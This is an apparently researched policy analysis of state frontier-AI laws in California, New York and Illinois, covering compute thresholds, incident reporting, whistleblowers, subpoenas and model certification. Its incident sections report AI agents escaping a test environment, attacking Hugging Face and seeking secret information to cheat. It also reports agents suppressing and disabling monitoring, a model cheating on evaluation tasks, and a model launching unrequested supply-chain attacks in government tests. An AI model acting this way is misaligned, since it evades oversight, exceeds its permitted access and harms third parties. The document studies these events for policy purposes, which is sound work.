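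A large developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue of a company in this group. The developer may worry more about the ban on operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT was also still hiring shortly before the portal opened. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by local radio station WRFA on a September announcement, describes the deputy director for the RAISE Act as the office's first full-time hire, though other Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law.

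Illinois will also require disclosure statements from large developers. Both states can use the statements to contact companies quickly, including those based elsewhere, but they need another source of information to find companies that don't file one.

SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check any customer that used enough capacity to train a covered model. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The records would have come from a company with no direct interest in hiding a customer's frontier model from the state, although it might have wanted to keep the customer happy.

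The checks would have missed many developers. Some of the largest train models in their own data centers and have no outside operator to report them. Others could have divided the work among several operators, none of which would have seen the total. The bill also covered only clusters with a maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster half that fast, running at 40% efficiency, could complete 10^26 operations in 58 days, so a developer could have trained a covered model on machines whose operator had no duty to check anyone.

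Still, customer checks would have been most useful for finding the companies that registration is most likely to miss. A new laboratory with little revenue is more likely to rent chips than to build a data center, and its bill would show roughly how much capacity it had used. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes such checks.

### Is compute the right test?

Governor Newsom made the best-known objection to size thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. For example, a model trained mainly on biological data could help design a pathogen even if its training took a small fraction of 10^26 operations. Whatever its size, such a model might also fall outside SB 53 because it was not designed for general use. The legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53's findings, writing that models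 from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require new legislation.

The kinds of models a fixed threshold covers also change over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model that had taken 10^26 operations with about 1.25 × 10^25. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more developers train models above the threshold. The law could then cover ordinary models while missing small ones with abilities that were rare when legislators chose the number.

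The main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, because it has to reserve chips and budget for the run. A test based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what the law is trying to prevent, but the developer would not know whether it needed a safety framework until it had built the model and tested it. The result would also depend on who did the testing and how hard they tried. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which developers must test their models and report the results. It is much weaker as evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and the three state laws do not use it that way.

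SB 53 sets out what a better definition should achieve. In its yearly recommendations to the legislature, the Department of Technology must consider whether developers could determine before training or release that the law covers them, and whether the test could be simpler. The archived statute, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also lists the aim of "definitions that are verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Developers can usually tell in advance whether they meet the current compute test, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it.

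The alternatives have their own weaknesses:

- A threshold that moved with the largest known training run would keep the law focused on the frontier, but a developer would need to know its competitors' compute to know its own duties.
- A spending test, like the one New York dropped, would cover well-funded laboratories. Officials could check it against invoices, but the amount would depend on chip prices and on discounts from investors that also sell computing power.
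- A rule for distilled models would close a real gap, but officials would have to find out where the training data came from, which the developer of the larger model may not know either.

In New York, DIGIT can recommend changes to the act in the annual reports it must produce from 2028. It can also consider additional reporting requirements, but the act applies only to frontier models, so DIGIT probably could not impose them on a developer whose models stay below the threshold. A lower threshold for notification may be the most useful change, and the legislature would probably have to adopt it. For example, the law could require anyone who plans to use more than 5 × 10^25 operations to send the state a one-page notice with the expected total and the calculation, while its other duties still began at 10^26. The state would then have a notice from the developer with the 9 × 10^25 model before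 that developer started reinforcement learning.

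## What can the agency find out, and how can it check?

A state has six ways to learn what the developers covered by its law are doing. Developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. They also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they report critical safety incidents. Employees can report concerns, and an attorney general can demand documents. The table shows how each channel works in California.

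| Channel | Who writes it | Who receives it | What the company can hold back | Public access | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developer | Everyone, on the company's website | Trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Yes, apart from redactions | None required |
| Transparency report | Developer | Everyone, on the company's website | The same | Yes, apart from redactions | None required, but large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part |
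| Summary of internal risks | Large developer | Office of Emergency Services | The underlying test results | No | None required |
| Incident report | Developer or member of the public | Office of Emergency Services | Anything beyond a short statement | Only anonymized yearly totals | The office reviews developers' reports |
| Whistleblower report | Employee | Attorney General or a federal authority | Nothing, since the company does not write it | Only anonymized yearly totals | The Attorney General can investigate |
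| Response to a subpoena | Developer | Attorney General | Whatever a court agrees it may withhold | Usually none during an investigation | A court can order the company to comply |

### Published documents

A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. If a company deleted a promise to test its models on machines with no internet connection, for example, anyone who had kept the old version could compare the two and judge the company's reason.

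Developers decide what to black out without needing a state official's approval. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Suppose a framework commits the developer to adding protections once a model completes a certain share of a set of hacking tasks, but the developer blacks out the figure. Readers would know that a threshold exists but not whether it is 20% or 90%. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to see the full text.

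In a transparency report, a large developer summarizes the results of tests it chose, and it can truthfully state that no outside evaluator took part. A company that lets only its own researchers use its most capable model does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

### Summaries of internal risks

For such a model, the confidential summary of internal risks may be the only document the state regularly receives. Developers submit it through the reporting portal described on the California Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. In Illinois, large developers will send similar summaries to the state's emergency agency (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

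The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the summary's value depends on how thoroughly the developer looked for such risks. If a company never tested whether its models could break out of a test environment, an accurate summary would not mention that danger. The default schedule of one summary every three months also allows delays. A company that filed at the end of June could wait until the end of September to describe a problem it found in July.

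The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are incident reports and whistleblower reports, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. The office must also limit access to staff who need the information. Confidentiality makes sense because a description of a company's security weaknesses would help anyone planning to steal its models. But it also keeps the summaries from independent researchers, who might spot a badly designed test sooner than state employees would.

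The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The sharing clause does not mention the summaries of internal risks, so it is unclear whether the Office of Emergency Services could send the Attorney General a summary that looked false.

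### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four events:

- **Compromised weights:** unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
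- **Deception:** a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes. Discovery may come long after the incident itself. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services.

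New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, her office said the period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Illinois also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, companies that monitor their models poorly get more time. One company might notice an escaped agent (a model that carries out a series of actions by itself) within an hour and another after three weeks, and both would then have 15 days to report it. A company could also spend time deciding whether an event meets the definition, particularly the clause on deception, which requires a judgment about catastrophic risk. Counting from when an employee had good reason to suspect an incident would make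 delay harder, but it would produce more false alarms.

The report can be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes nearly the same list for Illinois. The list does not include the agent's activity logs or the design of the test, which an expert would need in order to check the company's explanation. A developer that learns more after filing may amend the report but does not have to.

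### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, when its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the models had reduced guardrails for the test and were looking for secret information that would help them cheat. California later alleged in a legal complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20.

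No court has ruled on whether this was a critical safety incident. This analysis uses the publicly known facts and assumes that at least one of the models passed the compute threshold.

The clauses on compromised weights and loss of control both require a death or injury, and the public accounts don't describe any. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but that alone does not meet the loss-of-control clause.

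The clause on catastrophic harm is also a poor fit. Although the attack resembles one form of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, nothing in the published accounts suggests harm near the definition's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The more natural reading seems to be that a risk of a billion-dollar loss materializes when the loss occurs, though a state lawyer could argue that it materialized when the agents attacked. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also describes the law as setting a "high bar" for what companies must report.

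The state's best argument would rest on the clause about deception. Although the agents were in an evaluation, the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply if OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability and not to see whether they would deceive their developer. Their ability to break into another company without human help could also count as evidence of increased catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether they deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. An agent can escape through a software flaw without misleading anyone. If it steals the answers to a test and submits them as its own work, it misleads the developer about its abilities, but not necessarily about whether the controls are working. The answer would depend on records that OpenAI holds.

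Another episode may fit the clause better. According to the complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because OpenAI had deployed these agents, it would have a harder time invoking the exception for evaluations. The state would still have to show that the agents acted deceptively and that their behavior demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

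If the Hugging Face attack was reportable and the clock started on July 20, OpenAI had until August 4 to report it in California. It would have had until July 23 in New York and Illinois if their laws had been in force and their clocks had also started on July 20. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on July 21, before either deadline, so a shorter deadline would not have alerted the state sooner, but earlier discovery might have. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

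There is no public record of a report from OpenAI to the Office of Emergency Services, but the company may have filed one, because incident reports are confidential. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article, quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Even if the summary is accurate, his office could have learned of the attack from the news or from the company.

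### Whistleblowers

The people most likely to know about an unreported incident work for the developer. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the authority to deal with the problem. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to keep them quiet. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give any employee who uses it monthly updates on any investigation.

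The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law. The second ground will often be easier to meet. If a safety framework commits the company to a certain test before each release, an employee who knows that the company skipped it can report this without showing that the model was dangerous. The first ground can cover events that are not critical safety incidents, such as a series of escapes in which nobody was hurt.

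The protection leaves out many people who could know about a problem. An engineer who runs the company's computing cluster may see an agent contact an outside server but have no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law may protect that engineer, but it mainly covers reports of legal violations, and an escape that harms nobody may not be one. The protection also excludes contractors and former employees. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended adding both groups, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The change would matter most for testing, which developers sometimes give to outside firms.

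New York's act does not protect whistleblowers, so its office will depend more on what companies choose to tell it. In any state, an employee may have seen only part of what happened, but a good tip gives investigators the name of a test or the date of a meeting, and they can ask the company for the records.

### What officials can demand

Only the Attorney General has clearly used the power to demand such records in California. SB 53 gives no such power to the Office of Emergency Services or the Department of Technology, but a general provision of California's Government Code lets heads of state departments subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction. It is unclear whether the Office of Emergency Services could use that provision to check an incident report.

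New York's act has no inspection clause either, and Illinois relies on the private auditor. None of the three laws lets officials test a model themselves, whereas the European Commission can demand access to one. State employees could buy access to a released model like any other customer, but its safeguards might hide what the model can do when those safeguards are removed. They could not access an unreleased model.

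An attorney general can investigate an AI company under older laws, such as those on consumer protection, without a special AI law. Alabama has no law like SB 53, but its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as he announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

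California's investigation shows that this power can lead to a lawsuit but can be slow. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the attack. The complaint alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, claims based on law older than SB 53.

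IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have fallen outside the definition of a critical safety incident, in which case OpenAI had no duty to report them to the Office of Emergency Services. The number of cases is more useful than a detailed account of one for judging how well the company controls its models.

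The state says it still does not have the full picture. According to its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. A court has yet to decide who is right. If the state's account is accurate, a developer can answer a legal demand with much the same material it would have made public anyway, and the state must then spend months in court to get more.

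A subpoena also works best when investigators know what to ask for. If they request "all safety incidents," the company decides what counts as one. They can leave much less room for interpretation by requesting every alert from a particular monitoring system between July 1 and July 20, but to do that, someone in the Attorney General's office has to know the system exists.

### More reports, or better ones

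After the attack, Newsom and OpenAI both supported changes to SB 53. OpenAI said in August that the state should amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting recommendations would broaden incident reporting and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

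The broader definition would probably help more than the shorter deadline. If the law had covered any escape from a test environment, OpenAI would have had to report its other losses of control as it discovered them. The state might then have seen a pattern before the attack on Hugging Face, depending on when those cases occurred. But the Office of Emergency Services would also receive many more reports. If five developers each reported 80 cases in a year, it would receive 400, most of which might be minor.

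The office would then have to decide which reports to read first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also says the state will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. To sort the reports, it might be useful to know whether the agent reached a system outside the company, whether it interfered with monitoring, and whether a person or another company noticed it first. The present form has no direct questions about any of these.

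The Carnegie report discloses that some of its contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in these choices. Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, went to OpenAI. Both companies must file incident reports. The Carnegie report states that all three finished their work on it before moving, and their moves do not invalidate its advice on how to implement the law.

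The report takes its title from "trust but verify", an approach described in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53. Singer and colleagues say the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That overstates what SB 53 does, because the law gives officials no new way to check whether companies' reports are true.

Critics object that reporting will become a formality. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with a set of principles for AI governance and concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" where the principles call for verified compliance. The concern is reasonable, because the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required them, and the penalties now give them a reason to keep the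 wording general. The state's yearly report on incidents, first due by January 1, 2027, may not help much, because the office has to anonymize it. With so few developers, that could mean leaving out nearly every detail that would identify an incident.

Even a vague public statement can be useful once investigators obtain internal records. The California lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, and the state can only make that argument because the company described its testing in public. Investigators with access to internal records could also check them against a company's published safety framework, and SB 53 penalizes false statements about compliance with one. A modest amendment could let the Office of Emergency Services request the unredacted framework and the relevant logs whenever it receives an incident report, so that the state could compare them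 without opening a formal investigation.

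## Can anyone certify that a large model is safe?

With a developer's logs and unredacted safety framework, state officials could check whether the company had kept its promises, but they still would not know whether its model was safe to release. A company can follow its framework exactly and release a dangerous model because it promised too little or its tests missed something. Some proposals would therefore have someone certify the model itself. The value of such a certificate depends on what the signer claims.

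### Three kinds of certificate

| Certificate | What the signer claims | Main evidence | How the model could still be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process certificate | The developer followed stated procedures | Company records and interviews with staff | The procedures were too weak |
| Test certificate | The model reached a stated pass mark on stated tests | Test results and a description of the methods | The tests missed a danger, or someone changed the model afterward |
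| Safety certificate | The model will not cause serious harm | All of the above, plus an argument that covers situations nobody tested | It could not be, if the claim is true |

An auditor can support a process certificate with ordinary audit work, such as comparing the date of a test with the date of a release. The yearly audit in Illinois leads to a process certificate. A test certificate requires people who can run difficult experiments on the model or judge experiments that others have run. A safety certificate is a prediction about what millions of users will do with the model, including some who are trying to cause harm.

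The public mostly wants to know whether a large model is safe, and only a safety certificate would tell them that. California's legislature considered something close to such a certificate in the early drafts of SB 1047.

### The positive safety determination

The draft of April 8, 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), called this statement a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it could be used to enable any of the following harms, and if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model:

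- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million in damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other threats of comparable severity.

The comparison was with a world without covered models, so a developer probably could not have defended its model by pointing out that a competitor's covered model already gave the same help.

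The developer also had to allow for a "reasonable margin for safety", which the bill did not quantify. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can guide a novice through all ten steps of a laboratory procedure. One developer might sign only if the model got no further than the sixth step, while another might accept the eighth. Each developer had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests accounted for the margin.

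The hardest requirement was that the developer consider changes to the model after its initial training: further training, access to new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it.

A developer could make the determination at two points. Before training there was no model to test, so the bill allowed a comparison with existing ones. The new model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and have no greater general capability than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had a positive safety determination. This would have suited a company well behind its competitors, but it was little use to the developer of the world's most capable model, who had no suitable model to compare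 it with.

After training, a developer without a determination had to test the model and could then make one based on the results. The bill protected developers whose earlier determination was an honest mistake, as long as they reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the bill's other duties. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination would still have had all those duties.

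Critics said no one could honestly sign the determination. A chief scientist could truthfully report that the company had searched hard for dangerous abilities and found none, but it would be much harder to state, under penalty of perjury, that outsiders would not find any later with tools that did not exist yet. The problem was worst for developers that publish their weights, because they cannot control what others do with the model.

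The bill's defenders fairly pointed out that a developer only had to exclude the possibility "reasonably", which is less than proof, and that only a deliberate lie would have been perjury. The determination was also optional. A developer that could not make one could still train and release its model if it adopted safeguards and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. So the clause would not have imposed the ban on the most capable models that some people feared.

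But the critics were right about the statement itself, and later evidence supports them. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies could hardly have signed a positive safety determination for the same models.

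### What replaced it

By early June 2024, the determination had become an exemption that required "reasonable assurance". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) then proposed removing the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would instead need a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. Before releasing a model, the developer would assess whether it could cause such harm and adopt reasonable safeguards.

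This changed the central question from what a model could do to how likely it was to do damage. For example, a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent has a hazardous capability even if a filter blocks every question about nerve agents. Under the new wording, the developer could argue that the filter reduced the risk to a reasonable level. That is closer to how companies make these decisions, but an "unreasonable" risk is no easier to measure than a "hazardous" capability.

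The committee's version also required a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before release, starting in 2028. A later version from the California Legislature replaced this with a yearly audit starting in 2026. Its test was whether the model would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The word "materially" would have excluded models that gave only trivial help.

An earlier California bill would have let developers certify that a model lacked dangerous abilities. Under SB 53, which became law less than 18 months later, developers instead describe how they look for such abilities, with no judgment on the model itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's method a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

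### What a clean test result proves

A test certificate avoids predictions about everything a model might do, but the results can still support much weaker conclusions than they seem to. Suppose testers give a model *n* chances to do something dangerous and it never does. If it would fail at a rate of *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, statisticians set this probability to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

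p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 3%. After 1,000, it is about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If they see one failure in those three million, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in a million, and they need roughly 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down to one in a million.

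Three million trials are affordable if a computer can run and grade them. At ten cents each, they would cost $300,000. But if an expert needs an hour to judge whether each answer would help someone make a pathogen, the grading would take 1,500 experts a year.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. A model may refuse three million rewordings of one question for the same reason, so they do not count as three million independent trials. Random questions also do not represent real attackers, who search for a wording that works and then share it. If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, the failure rate in a random test is one in a million, but anyone who has found that wording may succeed nearly every time.

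However, a user who gets a harmful answer still has to obtain materials, do the work and avoid getting caught before causing a catastrophe. Testers also have better methods than asking the same thing repeatedly. They can give the model an easier task that any attacker would have to complete, along with expert hints and all the tools it needs. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence of safety than thousands of failures without help. Such evidence becomes harder to obtain as models improve and begin to pass the easier tasks.

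Scoring can matter as much as the number of trials. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If a state had required extra protections for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the scoring rule would have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them.

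Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen cars did with software that recognized emissions tests.

### What government evaluators found in 2026

Tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it doesn't. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The evaluators had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks and placed the model in a full simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to carry out the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of their task.

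An agency can interpret a result like that without three million trials. The models could carry out the attack, and under those conditions they sometimes did so without instructions. The test does not show how often Astra would do the same with its filters on, or on a real company's network. An agency could reasonably use such a result to refuse a certificate or demand more protections. If the models had never attacked, that would have been a much weaker reason to grant a certificate.

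A state would get less help from the federal government. The US counterpart of the UK institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). Its $10 million annual allocation is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the White House to change or suppress findings.

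Even if the center tests a model thoroughly, a state agency may never see the results. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new federal process for advanced AI remained confidential. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. The UK institute's results are an exception, but the institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

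### Why a certificate ages

Suppose an evaluator overcomes all these problems and certifies a model on March 1. The certificate covers the model as it was during the tests, with the tools and safeguards it had then. By June, several things may have changed:

- The developer has let the model run code and order laboratory supplies. Its weights are the same, but it can now do things that it could previously only describe.
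- The developer has trained the model further to improve its chemistry, and it now answers questions that it used to get wrong.
- Biologists have complained that the filters block legitimate questions, so the developer has relaxed them.
- Users have found a way of wording questions that gets around the safeguards, although the developer has changed nothing.

If the developer has published the weights, anyone can retrain a copy and remove its safeguards. The certificate may still be accurate for the original file, but many people could be using altered copies. The developer cannot recall these copies, even if it withdraws its own service.

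Testing also takes time. If a full evaluation takes six weeks and the developer updates the model every two weeks, the model will have changed three times by the time the evaluator signs the certificate, which will then describe a version that customers no longer use.

### Safety cases, renewals and narrower claims

One proposed answer is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used safety cases for decades. An AI developer would make a specific claim, such as that a novice could not use its model to make a pathogen, and divide it into smaller claims that others could check. The developer might argue that the model cannot explain the hardest step. If it can, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards would stop a novice from getting the explanation.

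This makes hidden assumptions easier to find. Suppose a developer's filter misses one dangerous request in 100, and a second system that monitors accounts misses one in ten. The developer could claim that only one request in 1,000 gets past both, but that is correct only if the two systems fail independently. If the same disguised requests get past both, the true figure could be as high as one in 100. A reviewer needs to see the calculation, not just a claim that the safeguards are 99.9% effective, to know to ask for evidence of independence.

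The main objection is that the company that writes the safety case wants to release the product. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the plane was safe anyway. A state would need reviewers able and willing to reject a well-written argument. The evidence behind a safety case for AI is also much newer than the evidence engineers have about aircraft.

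Another answer is to make the certificate expire whenever the model changes materially, but it is difficult to decide which changes are material. The amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A certificate could use the same threshold, which is easy to state and can be calculated by the developer. But a developer can weaken a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount, and can give the model a new tool without any training.

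If every change required a full evaluation, developers might delay security fixes to avoid the cost. A better rule would require a short set of automated tests after every update, and a full evaluation when those tests show a significant change, when the developer adds a powerful tool, or after a fixed period. This rule would still miss dangers that the automated tests do not measure, and could not deal with altered copies of open-weight models.

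The least ambitious answer is to certify only the developer's process. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran its tests and whether anyone overruled staff who wanted to delay a release, without predicting how the model will behave. But the value of the certificate depends on how demanding the required process is, and customers may read "certified" as "safe". The certificate should at least name the process, the version of the model and the date, and state that the auditor did not assess whether the model is safe.

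### What standard would a certifier apply?

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend stronger safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes newly signed legislation as a framework for certifying independent verification organizations, so the state will certify the organizations that examine models rather than the models themselves. It was still an open question what standards those organizations should use.

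The Government Operations Agency answered in November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the California governor's announcement, the state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the standards would cover safety, security and transparency, and would refer to national and international standards.

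Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into testing procedures. They would have enough access to assess models continuously and would give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Continuous assessment would help keep the results from going out of date, since the organizations would not rely on a single test before release. Regulators would also see more than they do from the Illinois audits, which give them only a redacted report.

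The recommendations would combine process certificates with test certificates. They do not require anyone to guarantee that a model is safe, and they include a fallback in case a model that has met the standards turns out to be dangerous. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.

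The hard part is writing the standards. Existing national and international standards would help mainly with process. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and gives organizations general guidance on identifying and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems. Neither sets a limit on how much help a model may give someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

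A usable standard for that risk would have to specify at least the kind of attacker, whether testers should switch off the safeguards, how much time and expertise they must devote to getting around them, and what result counts as a failure. The kind of attacker matters because a model that cannot help a novice may still help a trained biologist. One version might require 20 specialists to spend 40 hours each trying to obtain working instructions, and fail the model if any of them succeeded. If the state left these choices to the verification organizations, two of them could apply the same standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

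In June 2026, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a supposedly voluntary federal testing program had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Ball is a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, though he was writing for himself. OpenAI has an interest in how the government approves models, but his complaint about unclear requirements is fair whatever one thinks of licensing. Without a clear standard, a developer cannot prepare for the test, and the public cannot tell whether an official approved a model because of the evidence or because of political pressure.

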